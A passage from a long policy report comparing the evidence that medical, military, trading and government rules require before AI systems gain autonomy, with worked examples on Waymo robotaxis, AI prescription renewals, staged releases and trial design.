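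The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews, but not the testing, in cases of urgent military need. By law, the Pentagon must tell Congress within 30 days about any waiver, including its reason and duration, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

Outsiders can't tell how strictly officials apply the reviews. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that no weapon had needed one as of March 2019, more than six years after the first version of the directive. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has since disclosed little about which weapons have been reviewed.

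*U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026) reports that governments meeting in Geneva agreed on November 21, 2026, to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. The previous 13 years of talks had produced no binding treaty, and the governments did not decide whether the new rules would be binding.

### Trading programs

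The US market access rule, SEC Rule 15c3-5, applies to brokers that send orders to exchanges for themselves or their customers. A broker must have automatic controls that block an order before it reaches the market if the order would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, has a price or size that looks like a mistake, or appears to be a duplicate. The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them. The SEC found that Knight Capital had broken this rule in 2012.

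The rule doesn't specify how to test a new algorithm or explicitly require a switch to stop one. Guidance from FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, recommends testing and a way to disable a faulty system quickly.

The EU's standards for algorithmic trading, RTS 6, require a firm to test a new or substantially changed algorithm away from the live market before using it. The algorithm must not behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading, and it must keep working in stressed markets. The firm must then introduce it cautiously, with limits on matters such as the number and value of its orders. The firm must also be able to cancel all its outstanding orders at once, and its live monitoring must raise alerts within five seconds of a problem.

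Each year the firm must also test its systems at twice the peak message count and twice the peak trading volume of the previous six months. This may not be enough if those six months were calm, since futures volume rose nearly eightfold in the Flash Crash.

These tests are well suited to finding faults in one firm's software. Because each firm tests its own program, the tests are less likely to reveal harm that arises when several firms' algorithms interact, such as the collusion that Dou, Goldstein and Ji found in simulation.

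Neither set of rules requires a firm to show that an algorithm lowers investors' costs or makes prices more accurate. Brokers have a separate duty, called best execution, to seek the best result reasonably available for a customer's order. This gives them a reason to compare algorithms, but it protects only the customer who placed the order. Investors on the other side of the trade, or those who sold during a crash, get no assurance that automation has made them better off.

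### AI in US government agencies

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets rules for how federal agencies use AI. Its April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, is the only US rule discussed here that requires a written statement of expected benefit for a wide range of systems. The memorandum does not cover national security systems or state governments, so it did not apply to Utah's waiver for Doctronic.

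OMB requires minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI. According to the consulting firm ML Strategies (2025), this means AI whose output serves as a basis for decisions about matters such as civil rights, employment, access to government programmes, or health and safety. *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order*, a summary by the law firm Winston & Strawn, lists diagnosis, treatment and the allocation of care under public insurance among the health uses, so Medicare's AI payment reviews probably count as high-impact.

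Before using such a system, an agency must test it in a way that reflects expected real-world results and identifies the expected benefits. It must also write an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, expected benefit, costs, data quality and possible effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not develop the system reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk. After deployment, the agency must monitor performance and harm, maintain suitable human oversight, and give people a way to appeal.

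Agencies can support the expected benefit with numbers or qualitative analysis. A benefits office might write that AI will cut the average wait for a decision from 40 days to 25, which an auditor could check a year later. It might instead write that AI will improve customers' experience, and explain why, which would be much harder to check. The memorandum requires only a projected benefit. An agency that found no improvement after a year would have evidence against its forecast, but the memorandum sets no minimum benefit that a system must achieve to stay in use.

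Winston & Strawn also describe the exceptions. An agency can exempt a pilot of limited scale and duration if its chief AI officer certifies it, people can opt in or out where possible, and staff apply the safeguards where practicable. Medicare's reviews are due to run for six years in six states, so CMS would struggle to describe them as limited. The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct critical operations. Officers must recertify each waiver every year and can revoke it.

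Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to apply the safeguards to high-impact systems, but outsiders can't easily judge how well they have done so. Each agency decides which of its own systems are high-impact, and OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires it to report each one individually. Outsiders can tell from such a list that an agency has declared a system, but not whether it tested the system well or whether the benefit appeared. Agencies also struggled with the similar memorandum that this one replaced, and OMB gave them extra time for more than 200 uses.

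*The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler 2025) uses the term "intermediate instruments" for tools that turn broad principles into procedures people can follow. An impact assessment could do this for benefit claims, because it records the forecast before the system starts. The agency would also have to measure current performance and include it in the assessment, because a missing baseline could stop its auditors, as it did at Customs and Border Protection.

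### The rules side by side

| Field | Rule | What the developer or user must show | Who checks | Benefit required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medicine | 510(k) clearance | The device is as safe and effective as a similar product already on sale | FDA | No |
| US medicine | De Novo, for new device types | Probable benefits to health outweigh probable risks | FDA | Yes, though a surrogate outcome can be enough |
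| US medicine | Predetermined change control plan | Later versions pass tests agreed in advance | FDA approves the plan and the maker runs the tests | No additional benefit |
| English medicine | NICE evidence standards | Effects compared with current care, with stronger evidence for products that diagnose or treat | NICE and NHS buyers | Yes, but the standards are guidance |
| US weapons | Directive 3000.09 | Human judgment over force, reliability in realistic conditions, and legality | Senior Pentagon officials, unless the weapon is exempt | Military effectiveness, but not fewer civilian deaths |
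| US trading | SEC Rule 15c3-5 | Controls that block excessive or mistaken orders | The broker, with inspections by regulators | No |
| EU trading | RTS 6 | Testing, order limits, live monitoring and a means of stopping the algorithm | The firm, with supervision by national regulators | No |
| US government | M-25-21 | Testing, and an impact assessment for high-impact AI | The agency, which reports to OMB | A stated expectation, but no proof |

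The FDA is the only outside body in the table that must approve a system before anyone uses it, and its most common route doesn't require evidence of benefit. NICE has the most complete requirements for showing benefit, but buyers can ignore them. In weapons, trading and government, the organisation that wants to use the system does most of the checking itself.

Passing these checks is not evidence for a benefit claim. A company that cites FDA clearance as proof that its device saves lives, or an armed force that cites a completed weapons review as proof that a weapon spares civilians, is claiming more than the reviewers had to establish. A "no" in the last column doesn't mean that a system brings no benefit or that the rule is useless. Order limits, for example, could have prevented most of Knight's loss without any evidence about investors' costs.

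## What evidence should be required before autonomy is increased

Few current rules ask for proof of benefit, and people who want better rules disagree about how much proof to demand at a gate, the point where an operator must show stated evidence before giving a system more autonomy. Most proposals come close to one of four standards:

- Safety alone: the system is unlikely to cause serious harm.
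- Non-inferiority: its results are not worse than current practice by more than a margin set in advance.
- Proven superiority: its results are better than current practice.
- Proven marginal benefit of autonomy: the system does better at the new level of autonomy than the same system does one level lower.

### Who defends each standard

In a 2014 speech, Jim O'Neill, whom the Trump administration later nominated to a senior health post, argued that the FDA should approve drugs once their makers had shown they were safe, and let the makers prove that they worked after people had started taking them. According to Sludge's *Peter Thiel Ally in Line to Oversee Drug De-Regulation* (2025), industry watchdogs warn that the government could approve many ineffective treatments. The best argument for O'Neill's position is that regulators are too cautious because they get blamed for approving something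 harmful but rarely for delaying something useful. Trading rules in the US and the EU already work much like his proposal.

Utah's AI office defends a version of non-inferiority, arguing that AI renewals should face the same standard as ordinary ones. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of US state road-safety offices (GHSA), similarly complains in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people have expected driverless cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

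In 2017, a German ethics commission on automated driving said that licensing is unjustified without "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving", a rule quoted by Koopman and Widen (2024) in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, goes further and thinks robotaxis should be "magnitudes safer" than people before they expand, according to Sataua (2026) in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Koopman and Widen also cite a study in which a car four or five times as safe as a human driver was tolerable, but only one a hundred times as safe would be broadly acceptable.

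Koopman, an engineer, and Widen, a law professor, come closest to defending the marginal-benefit standard. They describe a "risk subsidy", in which a carmaker combines a good safety feature with an automated driver that is worse than a person. Suppose average cars have 100 crashes over some distance. Over the same distance, a new car with automatic emergency braking has 70 crashes when a person drives and 90 when the computer drives. The maker can advertise 10% fewer crashes than average, although the computer has 20 more than a person would in the same car. Koopman and Widen cite an analysis of one real automation feature that estimated 11% more crashes with the feature on than off, in cars that were still much safer than the average US vehicle.

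People who want AI to have more autonomy often assume that the added autonomy will bring added benefit. PHTI's *Clinical AI Evidence and Policy Requirements for Scaling Adoption* (2026) argues that realizing the full value of clinical AI requires moving to supervised and then full autonomy. A *JAMA* essay of August 2026, summarised in Physicians Practice's *AI alone may outperform your care team by 2030* (2026), argues that AI alone may soon give better care than doctors who use AI, at least in some parts of medicine.

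Medical Economics, in its article on the essay, cites a 2023 randomized trial in type 2 diabetes. Patients reached their best insulin dose in a median of 15 days when a voice-based AI adjusted it, compared with more than 56 days when doctors adjusted it in the usual way. That is a large gain over usual care, but it doesn't show that autonomy produced the gain. Patients might have reached that dose almost as quickly if a nurse had approved the AI's suggestions every morning.

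The American College of Physicians wants independent, peer-reviewed evidence that AI prescription renewals are safe, effective and equitable before doctors stop approving them. It wants evaluators to check whether the system misses important problems, as well as how often it agrees with doctors. But it also holds that AI should support clinicians' decisions, not replace them. If that is a matter of principle, like Heyns's objection to machines that kill, no trial could satisfy it, and it would be clearer to argue about the principle directly.

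### Three cases

The standards lead to different decisions. In the first column below, Doctronic wants to renew prescriptions before a doctor looks at them. The other two cases are invented. A broker wants an AI agent to carry out pension funds' large orders without a trader approving its plan. An army wants drones to choose their own targets within a set area instead of attacking only those an operator has confirmed.

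| What the applicant must show | Prescription renewals | Share orders | Drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety alone | Serious harm is rare | Tested limits cap the loss from a fault | Attacks on unintended targets are rare |
| Non-inferiority | Unsuitable renewals are about as rare as in ordinary practice | Funds pay about the same as with human traders | Civilian deaths are about as low as with remotely piloted drones |
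| Superiority | Patients miss fewer doses than with ordinary renewals | Funds pay less than with human traders | Fewer civilians die for the same military result |
| Marginal benefit | Patients or doctors gain when the AI acts before review, with no more unsuitable renewals | The same agent does better without the trader's approval | The same drone does better without the operator's confirmation |

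A safety requirement alone would let Doctronic's service go ahead even if it helped nobody. Requiring the AI to be non-inferior to ordinary practice is reasonable, but Utah would first have to learn how often ordinary renewals are unsuitable. If the rate were 2% and the non-inferiority margin 1 percentage point, a trial would need about 3,100 renewals in each group to have an 80% chance of success, assuming the AI was exactly as good as ordinary practice. Doctronic might pass the superiority test on convenience, but its service already offers that convenience with a doctor's approval. The comparison would also have to count what patients lose by skipping a visit. In Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, Mello points out that renewal visits are a chance to give preventive care.

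For the broker, requiring evidence of safety alone is easier to defend. The firm pays for most of its own mistakes, a hard limit can cap the losses, and a pension fund can move to another broker if its costs rise. Measuring the marginal benefit would also be fairly easy. The broker could randomly send half of its orders to the agent alone and the rest to the agent with a trader. If the cost of an order typically varied by 50 basis points, detecting a difference of 1 basis point would take about 39,000 orders in each group. But none of the four standards covers the harm that similar agents at many firms might do together, so a regulator would still have to watch the whole market.

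The army's case shows that safety alone can be weak evidence for increasing autonomy, because a drone that rarely attacked anything outside its orders could still kill more civilians than an operator would. Even a non-inferiority test has to cover total deaths as well as deaths per strike.

The marginal-benefit standard fits best when the decision is whether to remove a person, because it measures the effect of removing them. A system can meet this standard without improving outcomes, for example if it does no worse without approval and saves a doctor an hour a day. The MASAI trial similarly found non-inferior results with fewer readings. In a few cases, such as guns that shoot down incoming missiles, a person has no time to approve anything, so it makes sense to compare the system with the next best defence.

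The comparison can mislead if the human check was already ineffective. A doctor who gets five seconds per renewal will catch almost no errors, so removing her will look harmless. Duke Health AI Governance's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* lists what reviewers need to protect patients: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it, and the ability to intervene. An operator that has never provided these hasn't tested whether human review helps.

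### The case against waiting

Collecting evidence delays the benefits of a useful system. *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) gives the best-known estimate of the harm such a delay can cause. It uses a model built at RAND, a US research organisation, to compare selling driverless cars once they are 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Waiting did not lead to fewer deaths in the long run under any of the conditions tested, and under some it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

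RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of its 500 scenarios. In one, cars that are 10% safer go on sale in 2020, are about 90% safer by 2035, and account for 80% of US miles after 40 years. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, nearly perfect cars go on sale in 2040, account for 80% of US miles after 30 years, and save 580,000 lives.

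Few of the 1.1 million lives saved depend on cars that are only slightly better than human drivers. If use of the cars grows steadily, their safety improves steadily until 2035, and human drivers would otherwise kill 37,000 people a year, the cars save about 50,000 lives by 2035, roughly one in twenty of the total. The rest are saved later, by very safe cars that are already common because sales began early. So the argument depends mainly on assuming that cars improve faster when the public uses them and that early sales bring forward later ones.

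RAND explains that its model does not predict how quickly people will adopt driverless cars or how quickly the cars will improve, so it can't test the user's assumptions about either. It only works out what follows from them. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) extends the reasoning to cars somewhat less safe than people, which might save lives overall if early use improved them quickly. Both RAND articles warn that a public backlash after a crash could undo the gain. Kalra thought the right answer was "probably somewhere in between" releasing cars that are barely better than average and waiting until they are nearly perfect. RAND disclosed that her husband ran a robotics company working on driverless vehicles and had worked on Google's, and said that this had no influence on the peer-reviewed report.

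The history of airbags supports Kalra and Groves. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* cites estimates that airbags killed 320 people in the US up to 2009 and that frontal airbags saved 50,457 lives between 1975 and 2017. Manufacturers fixed many of the early faults after the public had started using airbags. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who wrote the paper, work for Waymo, which gains from faster adoption, but the figures come from others.

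### Replies to the RAND argument

Koopman and Widen object that nobody can tell at the time of release whether a car is 10% safer. They put the US death rate at about one per 74 million miles, and in 2023 robotaxi companies were claiming one to three million miles each. A car that was 10% safer would have to drive roughly 25 billion miles before the difference in deaths could be distinguished from chance, more than 90 times what Waymo had driven by June 2026. Counting injury crashes instead would cut that to about 90 million miles, but injuries are a surrogate for deaths. A regulator that adopted the 10% threshold would therefore have to rely on the developer's claim or wait for the evidence anyway.

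Critics also object that a net saving of lives can hide who gets hurt. In one invented example, road deaths fall by half but every remaining victim is a child getting on or off a school bus. Early release of autonomous vehicles can also shift risk from future road users to present ones, who never agreed to take part in a test. RAND's model adds up deaths regardless of who dies, so its results can't resolve this objection.

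Bailey and Erickson (2019) argue in *Selling AI* that talk of lives saved by driverless cars has crowded out discussion of other ways to make roads safer. RAND's model allows ordinary cars to become safer too, but both of its policies involve selling driverless cars. A government that can fund only one programme should also compare these policies with measures such as automatic braking in every new car, which may save more lives sooner.

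### What has happened since 2017

Nobody could buy a driverless car in 2020, and the ones that became much safer than human drivers did so in a taxi fleet. Waymo expanded one city at a time, and by its own figures had about 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers by mid-2026. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, a research institute funded by insurers, found 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, and 68% fewer crashes serious enough that a person would normally report them to the police.

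Waymo's cars reached roughly the level that Kalra and Groves treated as nearly perfect, at least for injuries, without mass sales, so developers did not have to choose between selling barely better cars in 2020 and waiting until 2040. But the cars got there by driving on public roads, which supports RAND's point that experience matters. Now that the evidence from some cities is good, the harm from delay elsewhere is more certain than it was in 2017. Scanlon and colleagues count 39,345 road deaths in the US in 2024, or about 108 a day, although no realistic expansion of robotaxis would prevent more than a small fraction of them soon.

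The backlash that Kalra feared has been partial. Cruise, a rival robotaxi company, lost its California permits for taxi service and driverless testing, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee. Waymo kept growing. But public trust is low. PPI's *Building Trust Through Transparency* (2026) cites a survey in which 13% of US drivers said they would trust a self-driving car and 61% said they would be afraid to ride in one.

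### Release now, test first, or release to half

A small example shows when it is worth waiting to release an AI system. Suppose an office handles a million cases a year and its staff make errors in 2% of them. There is an 80% chance that the AI system would make errors in 1% of cases and a 20% chance that it would make errors in 3%. The office can release it now and never revise the decision, run a six-month trial first, or release it to a random half of cases for six months. Either the trial or the half release would reveal the system's error rate, and the office would then keep the system only if that rate is 1%. The trial covers too few cases to affect the total number of errors.

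| Errors avoided over two years | AI errs in 1% | AI errs in 3% | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 20,000 | −20,000 | 12,000 |
| Six-month trial first | 15,000 | 0 | 12,000 |
| Random half for six months | 17,500 | −2,500 | 13,500 |

The good system avoids 10,000 errors a year and the bad one adds 10,000. Releasing now avoids an average of 0.8 × 20,000 − 0.2 × 20,000 = 12,000 errors over two years. The trial gives up six months of benefit but prevents the release of a bad system, so it also avoids an average of 0.8 × 15,000 = 12,000. The half release handles 250,000 cases in its first six months, which avoids 2,500 errors if the system is good and adds 2,500 if it is bad. After that, as with the trial, a good system avoids another 15,000.

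The best option depends on how likely the office thinks it is that the system is good. The half release does best when that probability is between 0.5 and 0.875. Below that range the trial is better, and above it immediate release is better. A developer who wants to skip testing therefore needs strong evidence that the system works, and should present it.

Releasing the system to everyone and checking after six months would in theory do even better, avoiding 15,000 errors. But the office could then compare the results only with the previous year's error rate, which could be misleading if the mix of cases had changed. Keeping a random 10% of cases with staff solves this problem and still avoids 14,700 errors on average. The risk is higher, though, because a bad system would add 4,500 errors before anyone stopped it, rather than 2,500.

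The half release loses its advantage if the office can't undo it, perhaps because it has already dismissed the staff who used to do the work. A bad system would then keep handling half the cases, and the expected number of errors avoided over two years falls to 12,000. Over ten years, the trial avoids 76,000 errors on average, the irreversible half release 68,000, and immediate release 60,000.

Permanent harm also changes the ranking. Suppose the bad system's extra errors kill patients, while the errors that the good system avoids are mostly ones that someone would have corrected. If each extra error counts for more than four avoided ones, the trial is better than the half release. At exactly four, both are worth 12,000, and immediate release is worth nothing.

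The example leaves out the cost of running a trial and assumes that six months is enough to learn the answer. Six months is usually enough for errors that staff can count within days, but if a harm takes years to appear, neither the trial nor the half release would provide the answer in time, and the operator would have to rely on limiting the damage.

### Registering the benefit and paying for the check

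Lobentanzer draws five planning principles from the gap between promised and measured gains. Under these principles, Doctronic would state the expected gain from its next phase as a number, such as a fall in the median time from request to pharmacy from three hours to five minutes. Doctors and patients would forecast the gain separately from the company's engineers, because both groups misjudge. The company would subtract the cost of human checking. It would write down and archive the forecast early, then later report the result in the same units. Finally, it would specify which patients and drugs should benefit, instead of promising the same gain to everyone.

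Lobentanzer cites a study of 5,172 customer-support workers in which an AI assistant raised productivity by 15% on average. Inexperienced workers gained most, while the most experienced workers sometimes gave worse help. A company that used the average to justify replacing its experienced staff's judgment would be relying on gains made mostly by inexperienced workers.

Lobentanzer turned the principles into a planning template, the Agentic Automation Canvas, but his review includes no test of whether plans made with it are more accurate. The plans are more clearly useful to an auditor, because they record the forecast and the baseline before the system starts.

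The time spent checking an AI's work and repairing its errors can use up most of the time it saves. Suppose an AI saves a clerk six minutes per case, she spends four minutes checking its work, and one case in 20 goes wrong and takes 30 minutes to repair. The repairs average a minute and a half per case, so the net saving is half a minute. The firm may want to remove the check to recover the four minutes, but it should first find out how many more cases would go wrong. If one extra case in ten went wrong and each took 40 minutes to repair, the repairs would use up all the time saved by removing the check.

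Scanlon and colleagues want developers to publish their benchmark before they have results, and to justify the period they report on, since a company could otherwise stop counting after a good month. They also want outside researchers to have access to the data. It is encouraging that Waymo employees propose rules that would bind Waymo, but the proposals are voluntary.

Independent evaluators need access to the data. The insurers' institute could not calculate crash rates for Waymo's rivals because companies must report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo publishes its mileage. The institute concluded that the federal data are not good enough to monitor a large expansion. Requiring every operator to report mileage would fix this cheaply.

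### Gates that expire and autonomy that steps back

California approved new rules for driverless vehicles in April 2026. Manufacturers must test with a safety driver and then without one before they can apply to offer a service. Each phase requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones, according to *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026).

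A 50,000-mile test can reveal a car that can't drive, but it can't show that a car is safe. According to Waymo, human drivers in its cities have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, which is an average of 0.19 per 50,000 miles. A car five times as dangerous would still have about a 39% chance of completing the test without an injury crash. The mileage requirement makes sense only as a first step, with limits on the service afterwards.

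An approval can also have an end date, as Doctronic's did. The operator must then produce the promised results to have it renewed, whereas under a permanent approval the regulator must prove that something has gone wrong. The term should be long enough to measure the registered outcome, or officials will renew approvals out of habit.

Waymo's freeway service shows how a company can return to a lower level of autonomy. Waymo began offering freeway trips in California in November 2025. The human benchmark behind its safety figures excludes freeways, so its strong record on city streets was no evidence about freeway safety. In 2026 it suspended the service and recalled about 4,000 cars after 13 incidents involving closed freeway construction zones, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*. It began gradually restoring freeway trips in late July.

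On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. Six days later, the California Department of Motor Vehicles declared the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred driverless cars from freeways. The department also pointed to a car that had tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles. Waymo says nobody was hurt and no cars collided. It paused driverless freeway trips in every city but kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. Sataua reports that the restriction will last until the company can show that its cars handle construction zones and emergency vehicles.

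The regulator acted before anyone was hurt and left the city service running, so the step back caused little disruption. But the May fix had evidently failed, and the state could have asked for evidence before letting the service resume. Waymo could now get that evidence by counting how often the specialists have to take over near a construction zone, which would estimate what its cars would do there alone.

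An operator can reduce an AI system's autonomy only while people can still do the work. A hospital that lets its radiologists go can't have people reading scans again within a week. Approval for more autonomy should therefore require the operator to keep enough trained staff, and to practise returning the work to them, throughout the trial period.

### When trials are barely possible

An army can't randomize which villages an autonomous drone will attack. It can switch guidance on and off at random after an operator has chosen the target, but that doesn't test how well the software chooses targets. To test that, the army could run the target-selection software silently while operators fly the drones, and record what the software would have attacked. Analysts could then judge the operators' and the software's choices without knowing which were which. This would measure how well the software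 recognizes the real enemy without letting it fire.

Silent tests work best where the radio link holds, but the main reason for autonomy is that the link often fails. The enemy will also behave differently once it knows that software is choosing targets, perhaps by disguising its vehicles as ambulances or setting out decoys, so a good result from spring may no longer hold by autumn. Military approvals should therefore lapse after a few months, or sooner if the pattern of failures changes.

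Delay also harms people in war, and the soldiers it endangers have a strong claim to be heard. A country under invasion can reasonably accept weaker evidence for a drone that attacks only tanks on a front line that civilians have left, but the same evidence would not justify letting it hunt men on motorcycles in a town. Where evidence is thin, limits on place, time, type of target and number of strikes can partly make up for it, because they cap the harm from being wrong.

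Shereshevsky argues that theory alone can't settle how military AI affects decisions in war, and that the question needs rigorous empirical study. An army that won't publish its records during a war could still give them to an inspector outside the chain of command, who could at least compare the numbers of strikes and civilian deaths before and after each increase in autonomy.

### When the software changes faster than the trial

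Reimer doubts that Waymo's totals show how safe its cars are now, because the company kept changing its software and vehicles as the miles accumulated. Medicine has the same problem. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Agentic AI may take humans out of the loop* (2026) warns that a self-updating system may behave quite differently within months of clearance. If every version needed its own two-year trial, patients would always get old software, and developers would have little reason to improve it.

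Evidence about one version can carry over to the next if the changes are small enough. If both versions are tested on the same 100,000 stored cases and give the same answer in 99.5% of them, their error rates on those cases can't differ by more than half a percentage point. Reviewers need to read only the 500 cases where the versions disagree to find out which is better. This comparison works for a system that gives a single answer, such as "renew" or "refer to a doctor", but works poorly for an agent that takes dozens of steps, because two runs will rarely match. It also doesn't show how staff will react to the new version.

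For those systems, a permanent comparison group is better. If a random 5% or 10% of cases stays at the lower level of autonomy, the operator can compare each new version with a current baseline from its first day, and can notice when a new version is worse or when people have improved. This takes some extra staff time and, if the system is good, leads to some avoidable errors.

A bad update can also reach every copy at once. Koopman and Widen warn that it could cause a cluster of severe crashes before the company could withdraw it, whereas human drivers rarely all make the same mistake on the same day. Operators can limit this risk by updating a small part of the fleet first. Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week, so a week's trial on 1% of its cars would cover about 5,000 rides. By the rule of three, a week with no faults would rule out only those that appear more often than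 about once in 1,700 rides. To find rarer faults, operators need to choose the trial cars more deliberately. For example, an update that changes how cars handle road works should go first to cars whose routes pass some, with a specialist at the wheel.
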